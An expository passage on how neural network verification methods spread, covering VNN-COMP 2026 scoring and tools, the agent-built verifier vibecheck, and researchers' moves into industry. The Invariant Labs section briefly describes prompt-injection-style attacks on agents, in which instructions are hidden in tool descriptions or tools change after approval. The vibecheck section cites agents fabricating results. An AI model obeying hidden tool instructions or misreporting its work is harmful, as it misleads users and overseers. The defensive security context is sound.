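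The historian David Kaiser studied the spread of Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that physicists use to organize calculations about particles, in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005). The diagrams need only pencil and paper, and Freeman Dyson published instructions for them in 1949. But Kaiser found that in the United States they spread mainly through postdocs who learned them around Dyson at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and then took jobs elsewhere. Verification is also a mathematical technique in a field full of postdocs. If it had spread the same way, the 2026 entrants would mostly be alumni of the founding laboratories or students of those alumni.

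The competition is a weaker test than either study because it mainly includes teams that had something to submit, whereas Collins also interviewed people whose lasers did not work. A group that tried to build a verifier and gave up would not appear in the competition. In 2025 one of the eight teams withdrew during the evaluation, and Kaulen and colleagues describe only the seven remaining tools. The entries can therefore show that some teams managed without personal contact, but not how many others needed it.

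### The file format and the scoring

Every tool in the competition reads the same two kinds of file. A file in the ONNX format contains the network, and a file in the VNN-LIB format contains the specification, written as a description of a counterexample. For the tent network and the rule y ≤ 0.6, the VNN-LIB file would list three conditions:

x ≥ −1, x ≤ 1, y > 0.6.

A verifier returns "unsat" if it proves that no input meets all the conditions, which means the rule holds. It returns "sat" if it finds an input that meets them, and it has to supply that input.

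The VNN-LIB format has a link to the field's forerunner in Genoa, because Pulina and Tacchella were two of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper that Ladner and colleagues cite for it. The first version borrowed its notation from SMT solvers but had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs differed in small ways. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. It comes with a grammar and ready-made parsers for use in several programming languages, and it can express properties that involve more than one network. Every benchmark in the 2026 competition's regular track had a version in the new format.

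The organizers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. Faster answers earn no bonus. The organizers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

Without this rescaling, a few large benchmarks would decide the result. SafeNLP contains 1,080 of the track's 3,373 problems, while cersyve, a set of control problems, contains 12. The drawback is that the ranking strongly rewards entering many benchmarks. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, solved 2,048 problems and Vanderbilt's NNV solved 1,991, but NNV finished two places higher, largely because it entered 19 benchmarks and Bright entered 11. A team that has learned the methods can therefore still place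 low because it had little time to support unusual networks.

### Personal links among the 13 tools

The table lists the links that publications show between each team and a founding laboratory. The Oxford group of Bunel and colleagues and the collaboration that produced CROWN also count as founders. The table leaves out joint authorship of competition reports, because organizers from many groups sign them.

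| Tool | Place | Home | Main methods | Link to a founding group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Illinois | Linear relaxation, branch-and-bound | Huan Zhang co-invented CROWN |
| vibecheck | 2 | Stony Brook | Most of the field's methods | Stanley Bak's 2020 paper with Vanderbilt |
| PyRAT | 3 | CEA, France | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound | 2025 paper with Katz, Johnson and others |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | George Mason | Conflict analysis, abstraction | None found |
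| NNV | 5 | Vanderbilt | Star sets | Founding laboratory |
| CORA | 6 | Technical University of Munich | Zonotopes, splitting | 2025 paper with Katz and others |
| Bright | 7 | Kent | Linear relaxation, branch-and-bound | Elena Botoeva's 2020 paper with Lomuscio |
| n2v | 8 | Vanderbilt | Star sets, zonotopes | Founding laboratory |
| SuperSimple | 9 | RWTH Aachen | Linear relaxation | None found in papers |
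| ACT | 10 | New South Wales | Branch-and-bound | None found |
| nnenum | 11 | Stony Brook | Star sets | Same as vibecheck |
| SobolBox | 12 | IIT Gandhinagar | Sampling | None found |
| Agate | 13 | Unaffiliated | Intervals, branch-and-bound | None found |

Membership of a founding laboratory does not predict rank well. Vanderbilt's own tools came fifth and eighth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

The co-authorship links for PyRAT and CORA came too late to explain how those teams learned their methods. Augustin Lemesle of the PyRAT team co-authored Cordeiro et al. (2025) with Katz, Taylor Johnson and Haoze Wu, but he had already published a rule for splitting inputs in a 2022 paper with Serge Durand and others. Tobias Ladner of the CORA team wrote a paper on proof production with Katz, Wu and two colleagues in 2025, a year after his team had contributed a benchmark to the competition.

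Researchers in Munich and at CEA, the French research organization that develops PyRAT, didn't have to learn about zonotopes from ETH, whose AI2 had used them on neural networks in 2018. In Munich, Matthias Althoff's CORA toolbox dates from 2015, two years before Reluplex, and engineers use it to calculate which states a physical system can reach. CEA also develops Frama-C, an analyzer for C programs, and abstract interpretation itself began in France in the 1970s. Two groups that share a method may therefore both have taken it from an older field.

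NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, is the best evidence that a team can do very well without visible personal contact with the founding laboratories. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen built it on the general framework of SMT solvers such as Z3, including the conflict analysis that Reluplex had also borrowed. Their competition entry cites 11 papers by the project's members, none of them co-authored by the founders or junior authors of those laboratories.

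In 2026, however, the organizers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, more than from any other tool except Agate. That count also includes missing counterexamples, so it does not mean NeuralSAT proved 94 false properties.

### Papers or code?

Bright and SuperSimple, which both use linear relaxation, help separate the influence of papers from that of code. Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva wrote Bright in JAX, a programming library from Google, and credit the papers on α-CROWN and β-CROWN for its bounds. The α,β-CROWN team's library, auto_LiRPA, works with PyTorch, so Peeperkorn and Botoeva had to write the calculation again, though they may have read the library's source code.

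Bright averaged about 91 points out of 100 on the 11 benchmarks it entered. This somewhat overstates its ability, since it supports only the most common kinds of ReLU network and did not enter the other benchmarks. Botoeva had also worked in the field before. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020), which she wrote with Lomuscio and others at Imperial, is about reducing the search that a mixed-integer solver has to do. That experience probably helped with Bright's splitting, but it did not include GPU-based linear bounds, which she and Peeperkorn could take from the CROWN papers.

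SuperSimple is the clearest case of reused code because it uses the auto_LiRPA library to compute its bounds. It solved 1,551 problems, 173 more than nnenum, an established verifier that Bak published in 2021. SuperSimple's author, Konstantin Kaulen, is an insider who co-organizes the competition and works at one of the universities listed for α,β-CROWN, but anyone can install auto_LiRPA. The organizers counted 14 incorrect answers from SuperSimple, so using a widely used library did not prevent every error in the program built around it.

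Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui at the University of New South Wales seem to have developed ACT by reading papers. Its search combines ideas from several published methods, including verdict boundary mining. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites work from ETH, MIT, Columbia and the β-CROWN team.

A tool's place in the ranking can be a poor guide to what its developer knows, as with David Shriver's Agate. According to instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, his earlier tool DNNV can install nine other verifiers with one command, including Reluplex, MIPVerify, Neurify, ERAN and Marabou. He also wrote *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* with Duong, Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer. Their method splits the verification of a large network into smaller problems that each need less memory, and another verifier solves them.

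Agate came last with a score of zero. It proved 254 properties, but a bug that Shriver introduced at the last minute corrupted its counterexamples, and the organizers counted 955 incorrect results. He has since fixed the bug. Agate also could not yet read strict inequalities, such as the condition y > 0.6 in the example above. Neither fault had much to do with bound propagation or branch-and-bound.

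### Benchmarks that contain experience

Specialists know how verifiers go wrong, and some benchmarks turn this knowledge into tests that anyone can run. SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, encodes 100 random logical formulas as neural networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, and Manino knows which, so a wrong verdict is easy to spot. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, in which some properties have counterexamples that ordinary search methods struggle to find. A verifier with flawed bounds may report these properties as proved.

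Another benchmark, Relusplitter, tests how well a verifier chooses splits. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrite an existing network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLU units, which give the verifier more cases to consider.

In 2026 the organizers also published their evaluation platform, so teams can run the same procedure on their own servers before submitting. Previously, newcomers had to ask a colleague in the field or wait a year for the next competition to find out that their tool failed under competition conditions.

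These channels overlapped on the mailing list. Clark Barrett welcomed its members in April 2019, and Taylor Johnson announced the first VNN-COMP there in February 2020. Of the 27 conversations up to February 2026, 11 were about the competition and two were about VNN-LIB. Three advertised jobs, including postdoc positions with Marta Kwiatkowska at Oxford, so people who joined to follow the competition also learned of openings with its founders.

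### Vibecheck

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines almost every method in the table of tools, including zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. They describe its branch-and-bound solver for GPUs as possibly new. The table below compares Vibecheck with the winner and with nnenum, which Wehbe, Bak and a colleague entered in the same year.

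| 2026 result | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, regular track | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 489.3 |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 1,947 | 683 |
| Counterexamples found | 1,182 | 1,161 | 695 |
| Incorrect results | 1 | 0 | 58 |

Vibecheck solved 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, a program that dozens of people have worked on since 2018. It also came second in the extended track, with 574 points to the winner's 600.

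The comparison with nnenum suggests that the makers' expertise was not enough by itself, since both tools could draw on it. But the two entries also differ in other ways, as nnenum runs on CPUs instead of a GPU, received only modest improvements for 2026, and took part in about half as many benchmarks. Much of what the coding agent added was probably labor. Supporting every kind of network in the competition takes a great deal of programming, and most of that work does not lead to a publication that would help a doctoral student's career.

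Agents can also supply some of the GPU skills that people trained in logic or program analysis often lack. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, had a language model move two functions of a particle physics simulator from CPUs to GPUs. One resulting program processed data 14.9% faster than an expert-written version. Automatic checks were important to this result. When the system recorded why earlier attempts had failed and enforced restrictions based on those failures, the share of programs that passed the correctness tests rose from 55% to 90%. VNN-COMP's public benchmarks can give a verifier's developers the same kind of feedback.

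Bak brought knowledge that few other users of Claude Code would have. According to Stony Brook University's *Stanley Bak*, he completed his doctorate at Illinois in 2013 and works on the verification of neural networks and physical systems. His 2020 paper with Hoang-Dung Tran, Kerianne Hobbs and Taylor Johnson was about speeding up the search through star sets. VNN-COMP lists him and Johnson as its general chairs. He has co-authored the competition's reports for years and helped propose one of its benchmarks, so he knew which networks are difficult for verification tools and where earlier tools had lost points.

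He and Wehbe could also judge whether to believe what the agent told them. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, names making things up as the main weakness of language model agents. He describes asking one to build and validate a program, then finding that even its demonstration gave output nobody would expect. Such a fault is harder to see in a verifier, because a program that wrongly answers "unsat" looks just like one that has found a proof.

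The competition offers some protection against false proofs, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers from vibecheck, even though the regular track included both SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. But under the rules, a false proof counts as incorrect only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. The result is good evidence that vibecheck is reliable on these problems, but it does not prove that the program is sound.

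Vibecheck's success has at least three possible explanations. Papers and public code may have contained nearly everything needed, leaving only the labor. Bak and Wehbe may have passed their own know-how to the agent through instructions and corrections. The agent could also have found good settings by trial and error, because the benchmarks give a score for every attempt. All three explanations fit the two months that experts spent working with an agent. The case also doesn't separate the influence of papers from that of code, since the source code of α,β-CROWN is public and the model may have learned from it during training.

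A more informative experiment would give the same agent to good programmers from outside the field. If they came close to vibecheck's score, the methods would no longer depend on anyone's personal experience. If they produced a fast program full of false proofs, the expertise still needed would be mostly in testing.

Checkable proofs would make it less important who or what wrote a verifier. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply a proof with each "unsat" answer, which Marabou can already do in some modes. Formal verification of conventional software used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects, but AI systems can now do a great deal of the proof work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of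 123 open-source libraries.

### Lasers, diagrams and verifiers

Anyone can copy a working verifier whose code is public, which was not true of Collins's lasers. The code includes choices that its developers never thought to explain. A program that loads auto_LiRPA gets those choices too, much as a visitor to a laser lab could copy the short lead. Teams without access to the inventors could therefore succeed far more easily than the British laser builders.

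A coding agent somewhat resembles Collins's go-between, who passes on advice without having built the device. Nobody in his study built a working laser with only that kind of help. But Bak had built a verifier before, so vibecheck isn't a clear counterexample. The laser builders could also see when their device failed, while verifier developers may not, because an unsound verifier can produce correct-looking answers for years.

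Early on, the methods behind α,β-CROWN moved with Huan Zhang from one university to the next, so Kaiser's account fits that period better than it fits the field in 2026. The physicists Kaiser studied also adapted the diagrams to local problems, much as verification groups adapted shapes they already knew to neural networks.

His international cases are closer to what happened in neural network verification. In Japan, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga's circle had already developed equivalent calculations, and physicists there could learn the diagrams largely from journals. The teams in Munich and at CEA were in a similar position because they had a related method before they worked on neural networks. But physicists in the 1950s had no code to download and no public problem set with automatic scoring.

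### The likely channel for each method

Linear relaxation spread first through people, then much further through papers and code. Bright, SuperSimple and vibecheck all use it, though none of their authors co-wrote any of the founding papers from ETH or the CROWN group. By 2025 even nnenum, which is built mainly on star sets, had a preliminary form of it that its developers compared to DeepPoly and CROWN. SuperSimple is the only one of these tools that certainly got the method through code.

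The evidence suggests that branch-and-bound spread through papers. The general technique is decades older than neural network verification, and the α,β-CROWN team took its search procedure from Oxford's publications. By 2026 the method was common knowledge. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains in one paragraph how to combine splitting, linear bounds and the multipliers of β-CROWN. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), which Katz and Haoze Wu from the Stanford tradition helped write, calls the combination of splitting and bounds "branch-and-bound", as other researchers do, and treats it as standard in most modern verifiers.

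Star sets are the exception, because they appear to have spread only through people. All four tools that use them come either from Vanderbilt or from Bak, who had published with Vanderbilt's researchers. Other teams may have been able to learn the method without personal contact but seen little reason to adopt it, since the tools built mainly on star sets finished fifth, eighth and eleventh.

Zonotopes and conflict analysis came from older fields, and several groups adopted them independently. The origin of good parameter settings is harder to trace, because teams tune their own tools and don't have to explain their choices. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Competition organizers hope to reduce tuning in future events, which would show how much of a high score still depends on a team's private knowledge of its own program.

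## What did alumni do at cloud companies, chip firms and start-ups?

None of the 13 verifiers that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 has a company as its home organization. Alumni did go into industry, but most of those with public records either started a company or took a job where building verifiers was not their main task. ETH Zurich is the best place to start counting them, since Martin Vechev's SRI Lab publicly lists its former doctoral students and postdocs with their later positions.

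### A count of one laboratory

The list had 19 names in March 2026. Verification alumni here are people who published on neural network verification while at ETH. Five of the 19 co-wrote the AI2, DeepZ or DeepPoly papers: Gehr, Mirman, Singh, Drachsler-Cohen and Tsankov. The computer science bibliography dblp lists verification papers by two more. Mark Niklas Müller worked on relaxations that enclose several units together, and Mislav Balunović worked on certifying networks that classify point clouds, the sets of points that a laser scanner produces. Max Baader, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on certifying transformers, brings the total to eight.

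| Post on the list | Verification alumni | Other alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Singh, Drachsler-Cohen | Konstantinov, Misailovic |
| Company founder | Tsankov, Mirman, Balunović, Müller | Bichsel, Bühler, Bielik, Raychev |
| Company employee | None | Birkner, Dan, Dimitrov, Steffen |
| Still at ETH | Gehr, Baader | None |
| Postdoc elsewhere | None | Ivanov |

Müller could go in two rows, since the list also has him as a postdoc at ETH.

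Founding a company was common throughout the laboratory. Four of the eight verification alumni did so, as did four of the eleven others. SRI Lab lists six spin-offs. The accounting firm PwC bought one of them, ChainSecurity, and the security company Snyk bought two others, DeepCode and Invariant Labs. Vechev had a leading or advisory role in at least five of the six, so students who wanted to start a company had a supervisor with start-up experience.

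None of the eight verification alumni worked for a company that someone else had founded, compared with four of the other 11. These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion, since four names drawn at random from the 19 would have about a 9% chance of including no verification alumni.

The alumni list is also out of date in places. It still shows Balunović as chief technology officer of Invariant Labs, which Snyk bought in June 2025, and Andrei Dan at Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which changed its name in 2021. It leaves out Marc Fischer, who co-wrote a 2021 verification paper with Singh and Vechev and later led Invariant Labs. Adding him would make five founders out of nine. The Dimitar I. Dimitrov on Fischer's paper is not the Dimitar K. Dimitrov on the list.

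### Who still worked on verification?

The next table covers the ETH founders, including Fischer, and three people from other founding laboratories.

| Person | Laboratory | Company post | Main subject there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiqi Wang | Columbia | Applied scientist, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Testing the robustness of code models |
| Vincent Tjeng | MIT | Software engineer, Google DeepMind | Putting machine learning into production |
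| Petar Tsankov | ETH | Chief executive, LatticeFlow AI | Assessing AI systems |
| Marc Fischer | ETH | Chief executive, Invariant Labs | Security of AI agents |
| Mislav Balunović | ETH | Chief technology officer, Invariant Labs | Security of AI agents |
| Mark Niklas Müller | ETH | Chief technology officer, LogicStar AI | Fixing software bugs automatically |
| Matthew Mirman | ETH | Founder, anarchy.ai | Software for language models |
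| Panagiotis Kouvaros | Imperial | Principal research scientist, Safe Intelligence | Neural network verification |

Only Kouvaros went to a company that still develops neural network verifiers as a main line of research. Wang and Tsankov still work on robustness but measure it by testing. Fischer and Balunović moved to a related problem, and the other three switched to other subjects.

### Jobs at Amazon and Google DeepMind

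Companies let Wang do some work on verification while he was still a doctoral student. He spent the summer of 2019 in a security laboratory at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Baidu built the Columbia group's interval analysis library into Perceptron, its toolbox for testing the robustness of neural networks. In the summer of 2020 he interned at IBM Research, and he and four researchers there published a method for training classifiers that are easier to verify.

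Wang joined AWS in May 2022 and led robustness research for CodeWhisperer, a program that suggests code to programmers. His best-known paper from this job, *ReCode* (2023), tests whether a code model still works when someone rewrites its prompt without changing the meaning. It uses more than 30 kinds of change, such as renaming a variable, rewording a comment or altering the layout. The model writes a program for each version of the prompt, and ReCode runs each program against a set of tests.

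Like verification, ReCode's scoring is based on the worst case. If a model solves a problem for four out of five versions of the prompt, an average would give it 80%, but ReCode gives it nothing. Unlike Wang's earlier tool ReluVal, ReCode covers only the prompts it tries, so a model that passes could still fail on a sixth version.

A proof was probably infeasible for these models because they have billions of weights and generate their answers one piece at a time. The specification is also hard to formalize, since "this program does what the comment asks" is not a condition on a few output numbers, such as y ≤ 0.6.

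Wang left verification gradually, since the GCP-CROWN paper came out after he had joined Amazon. His later papers with Kaidi Xu, another member of the α,β-CROWN team, cover other subjects, including how to tell when a language model is uncertain. He also worked on compressing code models to reduce the computation they need. In his Researchr profile, *Shiqi Wang*, which dates from October 2023 or later, he described his job as work on both the reliability and the optimization of language models.

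His homepage still listed the Amazon job in September 2025, but the newest dated papers on it are from 2023, so it is weak evidence of where he worked then. He has reportedly since moved to Meta, though none of his own pages confirm it.

Vincent Tjeng moved further from his research. At MIT he was the first author of the MIPVerify paper, and he also worked on training networks that a verifier could handle more quickly. The training encouraged sparsity, which means that many weights are zero, and stability, which means that more of the ReLU units are either always active or always inactive over the whole set of inputs and therefore need no 0-or-1 switch.

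At Google DeepMind, Tjeng helps programmers use machine learning in large production systems, with less engineering effort and less room for error. DeepMind also had a verification team, but his job is of a different kind. People in formal methods also want to reduce software errors, but he has not said publicly whether that shared concern influenced his choice of job.

### ETH's start-ups

LatticeFlow AI was the closest of the ETH start-ups to its founders' research. According to his own summary, reproduced by Founder Lodge, Tsankov helped create ERAN, the laboratory's public verifier, and two tools for checking smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). His co-founder Pavol Bielik had a different background, with a doctorate in machine learning, symbolic AI, program synthesis and programming languages, according to RegHorizon's *Pavol Bielik*. The other two founders were Vechev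 and Andreas Krause, a machine learning professor at ETH.

Investors first put $2.8 million into LatticeFlow, as Startupticker.ch's *LatticeFlow raises $2.8M to enable reliable and trustworthy AI* reports, and another $12 million in 2022. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that ETH helped set up, lists the US Army and Siemens as customers in *LatticeFlow*. It describes the problem the company works on as models that do very well in the laboratory but never reach production.

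Local robustness is only a small part of that problem. A factory cannot use a robustness proof to discover that all its training photographs of one defect came from the same camera, or that some are mislabelled. LatticeFlow's platform therefore looked for faults in the data as well as the model.

LatticeFlow AI now sells assessments of AI systems, mostly based on testing, to organizations that have to manage risk or comply with regulations. It developed the COMPL-AI framework with ETH and INSAIT to turn regulatory principles into technical checks. For language models, these checks are mostly benchmark tests, which cover a finite number of prompts. The company still mentions its founders' expertise in formal methods, and one of its engineers is Gregory Bonaert, a former ETH intern and first author of the 2021 paper on transformers.

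Invariant Labs worked on AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as reading files or sending messages. The company became independent of ETH in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Snyk (2025) credits Invariant Labs' researchers with discovering and naming several attacks. In "tool poisoning", an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool the agent can use. In a "rug pull", a tool looks harmless when the user approves it but changes later.

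The company's main product, Guardrails, sits between an agent and its tools and enforces rules. For instance, a rule could stop an agent from emailing a stranger after it has read a private document. Such a rule is a kind of specification, but Guardrails enforces it by monitoring the agent and blocking forbidden actions as they come up, rather than by trying to prove in advance that the agent will obey. It can therefore work even if nobody knows what the language model might do next.

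Fischer said that agents needed stronger security guarantees than traditional approaches offer. The word "guarantees" fits his training, but the safeguards Snyk describes are scans, rules and monitoring. A monitor can enforce its rule only if it checks every relevant action, and the rule still has to cover the right cases.

Müller changed subject more clearly when he co-founded LogicStar AI, which builds AI agents that reproduce and fix bugs in ordinary software. The company's website describes his doctorate as research on provable guarantees for machine learning and lists collaborations with Porsche, Mercedes, Airbus and the Swiss railways. According to INSAIT, two of the other founders, Boris Paskalev and Veselin Raychev, had previously run DeepCode, which reviewed code automatically. Müller therefore joined people with years of experience in that business, and LogicStar AI's product is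 closer to DeepCode's than to his thesis.

### A start-up that kept the verifiers

Safe Intelligence, an Imperial College London spin-out, is the best example of a company that continued its laboratory's verification research. Alessio Lomuscio founded it in 2021 and is its chief technology officer. Imperial's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* reports that its product uses verification techniques from the university's computing department. An undated copy of the company's team page, *Making AI safe and secure*, lists the AI researchers Kouvaros, Benedikt Brückner and Atri Vivek Sharma.

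Kouvaros had worked with Lomuscio and Elena Botoeva on the 2020 method for reducing a mixed-integer solver's search. The laboratory's tool Venus combines that method with bound propagation and splitting. The laboratory's other neural network verifier, VeriNet, uses symbolic intervals, according to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab. Lomuscio still leads the laboratory, so a researcher could move to the company and stay in contact with the group.

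Beyond these methods, the company's research includes H²V, described in the profile published with Michal Cichra's talk *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*. H²V checks whether a classifier gives the same answer when an image is rotated, enlarged or shifted. The image may have many thousands of pixels, but these changes depend on only a few numbers. H²V combines two older mathematical ideas, a space-filling curve and a Hölder condition. The curve passes through every combination of these numbers, so a single position on it describes the change to the image. The Hölder condition limits how quickly the network's output can change along the curve.

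A simple case shows how such a calculation can give a proof. Suppose the only changes are rotation and enlargement, and let m(s) be the correct class's score minus the highest other score. With two numbers to vary, the condition has the form

|m(s) − m(t)| ≤ H·√|s − t|.

If H = 2 and m equals 0.5 at two sampled positions 0.04 apart, every position between them is within 0.02 of a sample, so m can fall by at most 2·√0.02, or about 0.28. It stays above 0.2, and the classifier gives the right answer throughout. If the samples were 0.16 apart, m could fall by about 0.57 and the proof would fail. The program would then have to try more positions between them, much as branch-and-bound splits an undecided case.

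This approach only runs the network and doesn't have to bound its individual units, so it can handle much larger networks than most verifiers. Safe Intelligence reported in 2025 that it had validated image classifiers with up to 300 million adjustable parameters. But the proof depends on H. If the score can change faster than assumed, the program may miss a bad rotation. According to the same profile, the method is provably sound only under specified conditions.

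In 2026 the company also introduced Spec27, a product for testing AI applications and agents. Customers define how a system should behave, and Spec27 generates tests for robustness and security. It accesses the system as an ordinary user would, without the model's weights. This makes it easier to sell to businesses that rent their language models, but it rules out bound propagation, which needs the weights of every layer. Safe Intelligence and LatticeFlow came out of different laboratories, but both ended up selling tests for systems they could not fully verify.

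### Did alumni go to chip firms?

Public laboratory lists, homepages and competition reports do not confirm that any alumni joined Nvidia, Intel, AMD or Qualcomm. None of the 19 people on ETH's list went to any of the four companies. These would be plausible employers, because chip designers have used formal verification on circuits for decades and the leading neural network verifier runs on GPUs.

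Haoze Wu, who lists an affiliation with Broadcom through VMware Research, comes closest to an exception. Broadcom makes chips, but VMware, which it bought in 2023, makes software that lets one computer run several virtual ones. Wu's known verification project there was about job scheduling, not chip design. Singh was also affiliated with VMware Research in about 2021, while also working at Illinois, but Broadcom did not own VMware then.

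Chip firms have supported alumni in other ways. Shi received an award from Nvidia's academic grant program in 2025, and a member of Singh's group won a Qualcomm fellowship in 2022. Wu's CV lists a talk at Nvidia in December 2023 about using language models to verify ordinary programs rather than neural networks. These awards and the talk show that the companies knew the researchers, but none of them was a job.

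Chip firms did hire people with a background in logic, a neighboring field. The *Alumni* page of a University of Iowa laboratory that works on SMT solvers lists one former postdoc who later went to Intel and two who went to Groq, a maker of AI chips. These firms may have had less use for specialists in neural networks, or those specialists may have had other offers.

The evidence also has gaps. The *People* page for Clark Barrett's center at Stanford University lists only current members, so it can't be used to repeat the ETH count. Aleksandar Zeljić, who led a major redesign of Marabou as a Stanford postdoc, is hard to trace because the résumé that lists that postdoc as his current post is several years old. An engineer who joined Nvidia and stopped publishing would be just as hard to trace. A few such hires may well exist, but there is no public evidence that chip firms were a common destination.

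### What companies wanted from these people

Safe Intelligence's advertisement for a *Senior Research Scientist*, from about late 2024, required a doctorate in machine learning verification or robustness and a record of publishing at leading conferences. It also asked for experience of training models and programming in large codebases. The job included talking to users to find out what they needed. A second advertisement, for a less senior research post, accepted other graduate degrees in the same two subjects. Few universities train such people, so Lomuscio's own laboratory was an obvious place to look for them.

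Safe Intelligence wrote that knowledge of verification "is not required" for one of its technical jobs, *Machine Learning Specialist (Computer Vision & Object Detection)*. The specialist would help customers improve their models, so the company wanted someone who had built object detectors and knew how engineers normally test them. A verifier is of little use to a customer until someone has worked out which failures matter and how to write them as specifications.

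Snyk wanted the Invariant team mainly for its knowledge of attacks. Manoj Nair, Snyk's chief innovation officer, said the purchase would help the company find and stop threats to AI agents before they reached production. Verification researchers often know how to find attacks because they need counterexamples as well as proofs. Fischer and Balunović had spent years looking for small changes to an input that could make a network fail, and poisoned tools pose a similar problem for agents.

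Large AI developers describe their needs in terms of training. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* role is on a team that works to build robust and safe behavior into models before release. Someone with Wang's background could bring a habit of looking for worst cases to such a job, but would need other methods to act on them.

Amazon funded formal methods research, though much of it was about ordinary software. According to Amazon Science's *Clark Barrett*, its research awards to Barrett in 2020 and 2021 were for testing SMT solvers, running them on cloud computers and verifying programs. None of the three project titles mentions neural networks. In November 2023, Amazon funded work closer to neural network verification without hiring a verification researcher. Its joint center with the University of Illinois gave Singh a grant to verify the fairness of language models, and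 his group released a framework for certifying bias in the models' output the following May.

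## What became of DeepMind's robust and verified AI team?

By March 2019, DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, had a seven-person robustness and verification group. The group appears to be the largest of its kind that any frontier AI developer has had. Its members published at least 11 conference papers on verification in 2019 and 2020, but only three from 2022 to 2024. By then several of them were working on SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated content.

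### Three aims and a sister team

Pushmeet Kohli joined DeepMind in 2017 after a decade at Microsoft Research. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that his first concern there was making machine learning robust and safe to deploy, and that DeepMind's founders supported this. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, who had published on control and optimization, co-founded the robust and verified AI team. The other five members in 2019 were Sven Gowal, Po-Sen Huang, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Jonathan Uesato.

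*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) set out three aims: to search efficiently for a model's worst failures, to train models that meet a specification, and to prove that they meet it. Only the third requires a verifier. In one project on the first aim, the team took an agent trained to navigate mazes and searched for mazes in which it would fail. The agent matched human performance on average, but the team found very simple mazes in which the agent never reached the goal.

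Kohli called DeepMind's technical AGI safety team a "sister team" of his own. It studied problems expected from more powerful future systems. He thought the two teams had similar problems but saw an important difference in the language they needed for specifications. A small, restricted language is enough for an image classifier, but nobody knew what language could specify the behavior of a system able to take on any task. Kohli and his colleagues also listed learning specifications from human feedback as an open problem.

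### The link with Oxford

Kohli had worked with Rudy Bunel and M. Pawan Kumar at Oxford before joining DeepMind. dblp's *Rudy Bunel* page lists 2016 papers by the three on subjects such as learning to make computer programs faster. Their branch-and-bound work followed in 2017. Bunel co-authored the DeepMind team's 2018 paper on interval training, completed an Oxford thesis on formal verification in 2019, and gave DeepMind as his affiliation in 2020.

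DeepMind researchers also contributed to Oxford's work. Dvijotham and Kohli co-authored the 2020 paper on Lagrangian decomposition, the bounding method that Oxford researchers used to move branch-and-bound to GPUs. Kumar was still writing verification papers with Bunel, Dvijotham and Stanforth in 2024. A collaboration older than the team brought both a method and the people who knew it to DeepMind.

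### Training a network to suit a loose bound

Plain interval arithmetic gave the tent network a limit of y ≤ 1, too weak to prove y ≤ 0.6. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, kept this weak method and changed the network instead. Their program stores each range as a center μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

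μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the same weights without their minus signs. In the tent network, the first unit's output has center 0.5 and radius 0.5, and the second's has center 0.25 and radius 0.25. The output y therefore has center 0.5 − 2·0.25 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 2·0.25 = 1. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice, so a program can repeat it at every training step.

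Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss in the worst case).

For the worst case, the program sets the correct class's score to its lower limit and every other score to its upper limit. If training reduced both output weights of the tent network to 60% of their size, the interval limit would fall from 1 to 0.6, which is enough to prove the specification. But the peak would also fall from 0.5 to 0.3, so the network would fit its data less well. The number κ sets the balance between proving the specification and fitting the data.

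Matthew Mirman and colleagues at ETH had already trained networks with intervals, but naive versions of this training were unstable. Gowal and colleagues began with κ = 1 and no changes to the images, then gradually lowered κ to 1/2 and increased the changes. The table gives the guaranteed error, the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove that the network's answer stays correct. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs.

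| Images | Largest change to a pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Previous best | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
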